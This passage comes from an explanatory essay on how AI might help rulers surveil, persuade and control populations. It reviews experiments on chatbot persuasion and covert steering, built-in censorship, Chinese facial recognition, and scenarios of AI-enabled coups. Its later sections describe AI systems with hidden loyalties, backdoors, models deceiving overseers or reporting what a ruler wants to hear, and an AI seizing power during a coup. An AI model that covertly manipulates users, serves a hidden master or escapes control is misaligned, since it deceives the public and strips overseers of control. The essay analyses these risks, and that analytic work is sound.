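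It could, however, collect new evidence. The company that developed Webloc also promoted a product for running fake accounts on social media, which it called "virtual agents". Until recently at least, a person had to write what those accounts said. A capable language model could hold friendly conversations with all 100,890 people on the list at once and ask each what they thought of the government. Because their answers would not come from the same records, this check would come much closer to the independence that the organiser example needs. Wary people would say nothing, and others would boast of plans they did not have. Even so, the model would replace the informants who once made such checks slow and expensive.

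## Judging manipulation: how far AI can change what people believe

A language model that can ask 100,000 people what they think of their government could also try to change their minds. In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes this prediction and argues that it has come true in experiments, but that AI persuasion has had no visible effect outside them.

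Experiments measure persuasion among people who are already paying attention, but a propagandist must first get their attention. A propagandist can use AI for this in four ways, each with a different limiting step.

| Route | What the operator does | Limiting step |
|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion | Has a chatbot argue for a position | Getting people to hold the conversation |
| Covert steering | Has a chatbot that people already use slip arguments into its answers | Finding occasions to raise the subject without arousing suspicion |
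| Fake accounts | Runs many invented people on social media | Reaching real readers before platforms remove the accounts |
| Built-in censorship or slant | Makes a model refuse some requests or answer them one-sidedly | Keeping users away from other sources |

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Open persuasion can be honest, but the other three routes usually hide something, such as the chatbot's aim, who is really speaking or what an answer leaves out.

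### Open persuasion in conversation

The broadest evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, the researchers paid 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models, covering 707 political issues in all. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

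The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
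| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

Model size affected persuasiveness less than post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training, and the gap between them was larger than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Tailoring arguments to the individual added very little, though it is what many people fear most.

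The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with modest computing power could do the same.

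Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims by the models and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, it made more claims, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 16 points, or by 26.5 among people initially opposed, and that about 30 per cent of the claims it produced would be inaccurate.

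The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This may be because most policy questions have true facts on both sides. Conspiracy theories usually don't, and lying seems to matter when arguing about them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling the models to say only accurate things made them much less able to promote the theories, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

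Newer models are better at persuasion than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, the AI won over 48 per cent, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

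The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Its superhuman performance therefore depends on people reading several long messages, and a stranger who gets an unexpected political text is unlikely to read that much.

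Changing opinions is also different from getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that short conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed.

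Mobilising existing supporters may be more useful to a ruler than converting opponents, because a government that wants a large crowd at a loyalist rally does not need to change anyone's mind. However, giving a signature takes very little effort, and these experiments did not test whether a chatbot could get someone to march or to inform on a neighbour.

### Covert steering by a familiar chatbot

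A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience, so it could try to influence people during ordinary use, without inviting them to a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot with the usual commercial features and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it, and 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

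- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was to do so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The open group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

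| | Eight weeks of covert steering | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The 95 per cent interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations moves a person who starts in the middle past about 1 per cent of the others, and a shift of 0.36 moves them past about 14 per cent.

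One open conversation was thus about ten times as effective as eight weeks of covert steering, partly because 40 per cent of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to every user's home page. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

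Covert conversations that missed the subject explain only part of the difference, though. About half of the covert group had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued the intended side. Dividing 0.034 by that share gives an effect of about 0.068 standard deviations on the people it reached, still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect also had more time to fade, because the researchers questioned the open group immediately after its conversation, while a covert mention could be weeks old. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, about twice as large. Those people were not randomly selected, but the difference suggests that forgetting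 accounts for a good part of the gap.

The two lines of research are therefore compatible. Survey experiments measure how much an argument persuades people who engage with it, and the field experiment also measures how rarely people engage.

### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that they probably do, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open debate. Their argument is convincing for the case they tested, in which a company hides one instruction about one subject and tries not to get caught. Some of the researchers' choices even made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the subject comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. By contrast, only 0.04 per cent of conversations on the platform concerned abortion, and 0.3 per cent concerned immigration.

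The researchers also paid participants $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. This probably gave the AI more chances to influence them than ordinary use would, but someone chatting to meet a quota may be less attentive than someone who needs an answer.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that covert steering can be stronger when the user brings up the subject. The researchers gave some participants a chatbot with a hidden instruction to praise social media's effects on mental health, then paid participants to discuss social media. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect in the basic income study. The shift was 0.10 after three weeks and had nearly disappeared after nine. Hiding the instruction did not prevent persuasion here, so the covert effect in the basic income study was probably small mainly because the chatbot had few occasions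 to steer users.

Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 featured elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent featured requests for voting advice. If everyone were equally likely to raise elections themselves, a person who had 80 conversations would have about a one in three chance of doing so at least once, and a chance of under 1 per cent of asking for voting advice. But these conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely, whose minds are harder to change.

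Velez and colleagues also argue that a manipulative company would lose customers, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. But they trusted it as much as the others did, and there was no clear difference in how many messages they sent. The penalty would matter even less to a government that permits only one chatbot.

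Governments can also create the conditions of a survey experiment by requiring people to sit through a persuasive conversation. A paid participant who must finish a conversation has little in common with a voter at home, but more with a pupil in a classroom or a detainee. People forced to listen might only pretend to agree, however, and no experiment described here tested persuasion under threat.

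A less cautious company could raise its subject more often, but this might not achieve much. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but showed no sign of changing their minds more. Longer arguments would probably work better but be easier to notice. When the researchers generated openly persuasive replies to users' real messages, software that predicts people's preferences rated those replies lower than the covert ones.

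A company could also train its model to persuade, or have it favour slanted sources on crime, prices and foreign news so that users drew the intended conclusion themselves, but the study tested neither method. A superintelligent system might see natural openings that today's models miss, and learn from millions of conversations which remarks work. People would still have to care about the subject, and according to some theories of communication, there are firm psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. These political experiments also did not test the closer trust that scammers build over weeks.

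### What one percentage point means in an election

Suppose a million people vote in a race between two candidates, and 300,000 of them use a steered chatbot as heavily as the study's participants did. Half of those users already support the company's candidate, so the company can win votes only from the other 150,000. If the covert effect is 1 percentage point, 1,500 of them change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the gap changes by 3,000 votes.

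| Covert effect (percentage points) | Votes that change sides | Change in the gap | Closest result the company could not reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 (bottom of the interval) | 2,400 the wrong way | −4,800 | Any defeat |
| 1 (best estimate) | 1,500 | 3,000 | About 50.15 to 49.85 |
| 3.7 (top of the interval) | 5,550 | 11,100 | About 50.6 to 49.4 |

Covert steering could therefore decide an extremely close race, but on these assumptions it would not reverse a result of 51 to 49, even at the top of the interval. The company also could not count on it working, because the interval includes zero and effects in the wrong direction. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election than on basic income. They also got the 1-point figure by treating answers to a survey question as votes, which is a rough approximation.

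The study doesn't prove that covert steering is harmless either. A study with this design would need about 37,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 1 point. Nobody could detect an effect that small from an election result, so an investigator would have to find the hidden instruction or the slanted answers.

How many people an AI can persuade depends on how many give it their attention. If all of the same 150,000 people had one open conversation with an effect of 21 percentage points, 31,500 would change sides. If only 2 per cent agreed to talk, 630 would.

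CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns experimenting with AI text conversations before the November 2026 US midterms, sometimes to persuade voters. Other campaigns try to influence chatbots they don't own. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), the chief technology officer of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. His team built a system for candidates, so he has a reason to think so.

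The early results are unimpressive. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that AI adverts failed to move voters in the midterms. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often imitated in deepfakes (realistic fake recordings), won his Senate race in Texas, though he might have won by more without them. Adverts are also one-way messages, which tend to persuade less than conversations.

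Tadepalli argues more generally that if superhuman persuasion worked in practice, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. This is good evidence against a large effect in competitive elections, but much weaker evidence against an effect of 0.3 per cent. Rival campaigns that use the same tools may also cancel out each other's influence, whereas a government that let only its own side use them would avoid this.

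### Floods of fake accounts

An operator without a popular chatbot can run accounts for invented people instead. The operator has to create the accounts, keep them from being removed, attract real readers and influence them. Language models have made the writing cheap, and even small open-weight models can be persuasive. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, and evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts.

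Neither finding shows how many people these operations influence. Suppose someone runs 10,000 accounts that each post 20 times a day. If the accounts mainly follow and answer one another, almost no real person sees the 200,000 daily posts. The useful measure of reach is the number of different real people outside the network who read the posts. Counts of accounts, posts or even views are poor substitutes, because a million views could come from a few thousand people or from other fake accounts.

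A post is also likely to affect its readers less than a conversation would. In the *Levers* experiments, a 200-word message written by AI moved opinion by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with the same model. Someone scrolling past a post would also give it far less attention than the experiments' paid participants gave the message.

Posts can spread further if the people they convince repeat them, but evidence suggests that people misled about a conspiracy theory may not pass the claim on. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations with AI models. Models that argued against a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on these posts, while models that argued for one had little effect. However, people may write differently when they post on real social media.

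For social control, fake accounts may be more useful for changing what people think others believe than for changing their own views. According to political research summarised in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), joining a protest is dangerous when few others are likely to come, so people decide partly on what they expect others to do. A government could use thousands of invented loyalists to make its opponents feel alone without changing anyone's opinion of it. The persuasion experiments described above would miss this effect because they ask people about their own views.

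This use is theoretical, and it would still depend on reaching real readers. More capable AI could give every fake account a consistent personality and a convincing history, making the accounts harder for platforms to recognise by their writing. But people would have no more time to read, so the fake accounts would compete with each other for attention. If people came to assume that most accounts were fake, they would discount real appeals from dissidents as well as government propaganda, and a ruler might consider that worthwhile.

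### Slant and censorship built into a model

A model that slants its answers only when users ask about politics does not have to raise the subject itself. Its owner can create the slant through a hidden instruction or training. Training could also produce a hidden loyalty, which is a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate the fear that companies could steer what millions of users believe. It shows that a widely used chatbot can suddenly start pushing a political claim, but the claims were much too obvious to be good covert propaganda, since anyone who asked about baseball and read about South Africa would know something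 was wrong. Users might not notice a one-sided answer to a question about South Africa itself.

Most models will follow an instruction to slant their answers. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States for authoritarian views, such as support for harming people whom the authorities condemn. Without special instructions, the models expressed such views in less than 8 per cent of realistic writing tasks about politics. Given a simple hidden instruction to promote authoritarian views secretly, 15 of the 17 became more authoritarian. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused. YandexGPT 5 Lite changed little, and the researchers could not explain why.

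Writing such an instruction takes no technical skill, so anyone who runs a service on one of these models could do it. However, many of the 17 models were small or inexpensive, and the researchers tested them with single requests in English, often using other AI models as judges. The benchmark measures what models write rather than its effect on readers, and the basic income experiment suggests that a slanted answer may change few minds.

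Refusals by AI models can serve political control without changing anyone's mind. Liu and colleagues asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the names of the cities and the word for the government in each request.

| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86% | 24% | 29% |
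| Four developed in the United States | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 37% | 22% | 22% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers made the same request about Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people (60 per cent) than requests to express an opinion (33 per cent). Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54 per cent of requests to organise it. Earlier research found that Chinese censors had a similar priority, often leaving criticism online but removing posts that could bring people together.

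These refusals could come from developers' caution about regulation, from the training data or from general safety training, so the similarity does not prove that the Chinese government ordered them. American models showed the same pattern more weakly, which suggests that Chinese regulation is not the whole explanation.

A determined user can also get around a refusal easily. Liu and colleagues reworded requests that Chinese models had refused in English and recovered 74.5 per cent of the help first refused. An organiser can also write a petition without AI or use another model. Built-in censorship therefore works mainly by making political activity less convenient, which may deter people who are only mildly interested. It becomes more powerful as people rely more on AI for everyday writing and translation, especially where the government blocks the alternatives.

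Restrictions on what a model says can also be hard to see. The models avoided the request without openly refusing in 23 per cent of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English. They might suggest official channels or offer heavily qualified advice, which a user could easily mistake for the best help available. If developers have trained the restrictions into an open-weight model, every copy may also have them, including copies run in other countries.

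Today's restrictions are cruder than a careful ruler would want. The Chinese models refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, although three of them correctly classified such criticism as harmless to public order in this sense 95 per cent of the time. Rulers can benefit from criticism because it reveals corruption and failing policies before they cause unrest. A more capable model, or one with better-adjusted restrictions, could let people complain freely, refuse to help them organise, and give the government a record of their complaints and attempts to organise.

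## What lasting control of a population would require

Surveillance identifies a ruler's opponents, and persuasion might reduce their number, but neither forces anyone to obey. To keep power for long, a ruler also needs people who will make arrests and enforce other orders, allies who stay united, enough revenue to pay them, and a successor who will carry on the system.

### Why rulers depend on other people

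East Germany shows that a government can watch its people closely and still lose control of them. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. On 9 October that year, around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces who had gathered to stop them stood aside. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991, Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take over, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

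People usually refuse orders quietly, as when informers leave things out of their reports or clerks lose files. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that government employees have discretion in how they carry out orders, and can leak those they think are illegitimate. Governments also have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff.

Drawing on research in political science, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon or overthrow him. The economist Ludwig von Mises, whom Caplan (2008) quotes in the *Review of Austrian Economics*, made the broader claim that even an autocrat was doomed to fail if he antagonised public opinion. That seems too strong, because some widely hated rulers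 have died in office.

Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Plotters have sometimes needed only a few battalions, when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Each soldier's choice depends partly on what he expects the others to do, so plotters try to make their success look inevitable.

Ordinary people have some power too, because they produce the government's revenue. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, argues that democracies could flourish after the Industrial Revolution because nations needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive. Governments funded by natural resources need their citizens less and are often less accountable to them. Davidson and colleagues expect a similar effect if a government gets most of its revenue from AI companies. A general strike would then do it little harm, especially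 if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

Software could weaken these checks without replacing everyone. Suppose a ruler needs 100,000 enforcers, but only 20,000 people in the country would obey every order. The other 80,000 posts have to go to people who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If software did enough of the work to cut the force to 20,000, the ruler could fill every post with someone who would obey.

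### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI already does some of the work of controlling a population comes from Chinese local government. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly 3 million government contracts. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police and other security bodies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

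The researchers first asked whether unrest leads governments to buy this technology. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, from one quarter to the next. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the following quarter. That means 18 extra incidents led to very roughly 0.7 extra contracts. Purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by about 0.4 standard deviations.

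Unrest and AI purchases might both rise for some other reason, such as a local economic boom. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that could be predicted from the weather. A thunderstorm can prevent a protest only if one would otherwise have happened, so they combined local weather with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Using only this predicted unrest, they estimated a larger effect on AI purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

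It is harder to find out whether the technology works, because governments buy the most of it where unrest is most common. The researchers used the weather again, this time to test whether conditions that usually go with unrest produced less of it in places that had already bought a lot of AI. An increase of one standard deviation in accumulated AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

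The reduction was more than half for a larger combined stock of AI and cameras, while cameras alone made no clear difference. But the combined stock reduced unrest only in weather that made unrest more likely. In average weather, places with more AI and cameras had somewhat more unrest, perhaps because their governments had bought the equipment expecting trouble.

Better-run prefectures might both buy more technology and have fewer protests. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at facial-recognition AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals. It had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that use by the police mattered. But prefectures did not receive the technology at random, so some other difference between them could still explain part of the result.

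Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is some evidence that AI can reduce the number of people rulers need on the street, but it covers only new recruits, not the whole force.

The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of a first security contract that followed unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The government's spending on control thus paid for better tools, some of which were exported.

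Beraja and colleagues say that their findings do not mean China's stability rests mainly on AI. They measured incidents of local unrest, of which about a quarter were protests and the rest were demands and threats, such as calls for a leader to step down. A government can have fewer such incidents and still fall because of a split in its leadership, which facial recognition on the streets would do little to prevent. The data also end in 2020, before language models could do much office work.

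### How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* considers much stronger systems, which surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain. They divide the computing power they expect the company to have, about 10²³ operations a second, by that of a brain. The range is wide because the brain's computing power is unknown, and estimates run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

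They identify three ways in which such systems could make a coup easier.

A workforce loyal to one leader is the most direct. It could come about in four steps.

1. A government replaces officials and soldiers with AI, because it is cheaper or because a rival's army is doing the same.
2. The head of state asks for the systems to follow his orders. He often has a good argument, since he is formally the head of the armed forces and it is difficult to write rules for when a machine should refuse. A war or another emergency may cut short the testing.
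3. He gives an illegal order. Human staff might have refused or told a journalist, but the machines carry it out.
4. Once in power, he replaces his remaining human allies too, so that none of them can turn on him.

A hidden loyalty could put the same machines under the control of someone outside the chain of command. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is best placed to create one. He could replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him and have them train the next generation to serve him secretly. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next. Years later, the army might buy a system that passes every security test and follows its generals' orders until the coup.

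Exclusive access to superior AI could make a coup possible even if no government had automated its army. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer companies to be able to afford the most advanced systems, and fewer people inside each company to have full use of them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies will use their most capable systems internally first, and may never release some of them. A small group with such a system could break into military computers, or design weapons and have robots build them in secret. The group could also use the system to find gaps in the constitution and weak points in the opposition.

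These dangers can reinforce each other. An executive whose AI workforce obeys only him can order it to build hidden loyalties into AI systems. A system secretly loyal to him can do poor work for everyone else, which gives him exclusive access to its full abilities.

The steps differ greatly in how much of them anyone has seen.

| Premise | Evidence so far | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work of officials | Agents complete software tasks that take people a week; Beraja and colleagues found lower police hiring after AI purchases | Reliable work on open-ended tasks without supervision |
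| AI can replace soldiers and police | Militaries use drones and other partly automated weapons, but no army has replaced its soldiers | Machines that can hold a city and make arrests without human crews |
| Developers can train in a hidden loyalty | Researchers have built models that conceal their aims until they can act on them | A loyalty that survives expert inspection and passes from one model to the next |
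| A small group can keep much better AI to itself | A few companies lead, and Anthropic at first restricted a model with unusual hacking ability | A lead that lasts; open-weight models have been a year or less behind on several general measures |

A coup would not need everything in this table. A leader who could automate the army would not need a hidden loyalty, and a company with exclusive access to superior AI might not need the army at all. Multiplying the four probabilities together would therefore understate the danger. Each route still depends on at least one thing that nobody has demonstrated. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the deception in today's models is basic and easy to discover, and that creating a hidden loyalty in secret would be very difficult because it takes so much technical work.

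In the route closest to present evidence, an elected leader would gradually remove the checks on his office, as several have done without AI. Cheap AI labour would let him use existing laws against his opponents. Suppose a tax office has the staff to audit 1 per cent of businesses each year. If AI let it audit all of them, the leader could have it prosecute only the newspapers and donors that oppose him, most of which have probably made some mistake in their accounts. He would need compliant officials, or software to replace them, but he would not need robots or a lead over other countries.

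Davidson and colleagues expect many leaders to be opportunists who would try any of this only if they had an easy chance, which is one reason they believe safeguards could reduce the risk to very low levels. They make no claim about how many leaders would try.

### Can the ruler trust the machines?

A ruler who replaces 100,000 police officers with a system that 200 engineers maintain still depends on other people. Each engineer also has far more power than an officer had, because one engineer who changes sides might take control of the whole force. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overthrows the government that owns it. An engineer or a foreign hacker could prepare for this by inserting a backdoor, a concealed way of taking control.

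The ruler could divide the work among several companies, so that no group of engineers controls enough machines to threaten him. But he would then have to keep the companies from combining against him, as earlier rulers had to balance the army against the secret police. The need for human cooperation would still limit his power, although he would need it from far fewer people.

He could instead have AI maintain the AI, which would remove the engineers but also the people who could tell him whether the system was really loyal. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about the report on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust it to seize power and can't easily use people to control it while it does so. If the AI has aims of its own, the coup is a very good time for it to act on them. Davidson and colleagues accept that such a coup might succeed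 only until the AI took power for itself.

The difficulty of verifying an AI's loyalty protects the public only if would-be dictators know about it and take it seriously. A cautious one might wait for better ways to verify loyalty, but one who was reckless, or who expected to go to prison if he lost the next election, might go ahead anyway. The population would gain nothing if he then lost control to the AI.

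Rulers also have to rely on what their subordinates tell them. During China's Great Leap Forward in the late 1950s, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests. The state took grain on the basis of those reports, which contributed to one of the worst famines in history. An AI system has no career to protect, so it might report more honestly. But training it to satisfy the ruler may teach it to report what he wants to hear. A system secretly loyal to someone else could also mislead him on purpose.

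He can guard against some of this by comparing systems from different developers or checking their reports against physical evidence. Satellite images can show whether a field has a crop, but not whether a general is loyal. Automated rule might therefore work quite well for harvests and taxes but lead to serious mistakes about people.

A government can survive even serious errors, as the Chinese Communist Party did when it stayed in power through the famine. False reports make a ruler likely to govern badly, but they are much weaker evidence that he will lose power.

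### Opponents with AI of their own

Davidson and colleagues agree that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same AI, because different groups could keep each other in check. Their argument depends on unequal access to AI, and experts disagree about how unequal access will become. Amadori and colleagues describe one school of thought in which the first state or company to build superintelligent AI gains overwhelming power over the rest, because AI speeds up AI research and the leader's advantage keeps growing. Another school expects AI to automate a lot of work without letting any one actor dominate.

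A modest lead in AI could matter a good deal. At the pace METR measured, an opposition movement with a model one year behind the government's could be limited to software tasks a tenth as long. This would be a severe handicap in a contest to break into or defend computer networks, though not in much of the movement's other work, such as translating leaflets or finding an illegal clause in a new law.

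Giving citizens AI as capable as the government's would also not make the two sides equal, because the government would still have the police and the prisons. A citizen's AI can draft an excellent appeal to a court, but a favorable judgment has little effect if the machines that enforce the law obey only the president. Access to AI is therefore most useful to institutions that have power of their own, such as parliaments, courts and regional governments.

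Foreign states are another check. If a group seizes one country, others can shelter its exiles, refuse to trade with it or arm its opponents. Davidson and colleagues think this check might fail if the coup happened in the country that leads the world in AI, since the new rulers might then dominate the rest. Dominating other countries requires a much greater lead than taking over a single state does.

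A regime can also become less repressive while power stays concentrated. In a post on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own citizens after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping allowed the Chinese to return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. Both countries remained one-party states. Showing that AI would make tyranny last therefore requires showing both that one person could control the army, the police and the economy, and that the tyranny would continue after that person's death.

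### Could a dictatorship become permanent?

The argument that control of a population could last is older than modern AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of an existential risk, one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. *Existential risk*, a reference article by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example. Bostrom also defined a "singleton", a world order in which a single decision-making body at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be good or bad, but a bad one would have no rival to remove it.

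Caplan examined how a totalitarian government might reach that position in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). He noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and asked whether this was luck. According to the extracts he published in 2005, the weak point is succession. A regime lasts if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last one did. But a totalitarian state with free rivals must learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and learning from them exposes its future leaders to ideas that undermine their belief.

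Caplan concluded that the great dangers were any technology that helped to solve the problem of succession, and movement towards a world government, which would remove the free rivals. In a later post on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 per cent a century. He admitted that the estimate was partly guesswork, and he made it long before capable language models existed.

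AI could help with succession in a way that Caplan's extracts do not consider. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. The ruler would die, but his AI officials would not age, retire or become disloyal. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive for centuries because people can copy the text unchanged.

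People have used the same scriptures to defend both slavery and its abolition, so an unchanged text doesn't guarantee unchanged rule. With an AI official, the regime could copy the interpreter along with the text, but a model that never changed would gradually become outdated. Its owners would have to update it to deal with new weapons or new forms of dissent, and each update could change its aims, either by accident or because somebody tampered with it. A world government without rivals would need fewer updates, which is another reason why rivals matter so much to the argument.

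AI might weaken the effect of rivals too. A closed state could use AI to study foreign science instead of having to send future leaders abroad to learn it. Davidson and colleagues think outside states could still prevent a regime that controlled only one country from locking in its rule, unless governments agreed not to interfere with each other and had AI enforce the agreement indefinitely. No technology available today could enforce such a treaty against the wishes of the states that signed it.

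To control a population permanently, a regime would need a very low yearly risk of collapse. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year would last a century on average, but would have about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. If AI halved the yearly risk, the average would rise to two centuries and the chance of reaching a thousand years to about 1 in 150. To have an even chance of lasting that long, the regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 per cent throughout. It would have to deal with nearly every cause of collapse, including civil war, economic failure and faults in its own machines.

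According to the overview *Stable totalitarianism*, no totalitarian state has come close to the world dominance that lasting stability would require. The empirical work on AI and autocracy can't show whether AI would change this, because somewhat fewer protests over six years are very little evidence about the next thousand years. The claim that AI could make a regime permanent therefore still rests on arguments about AI systems far more capable than today's. AI could much more plausibly keep a dictatorship in power for a few extra decades, since that would require only cheaper policing and fewer reluctant officials.

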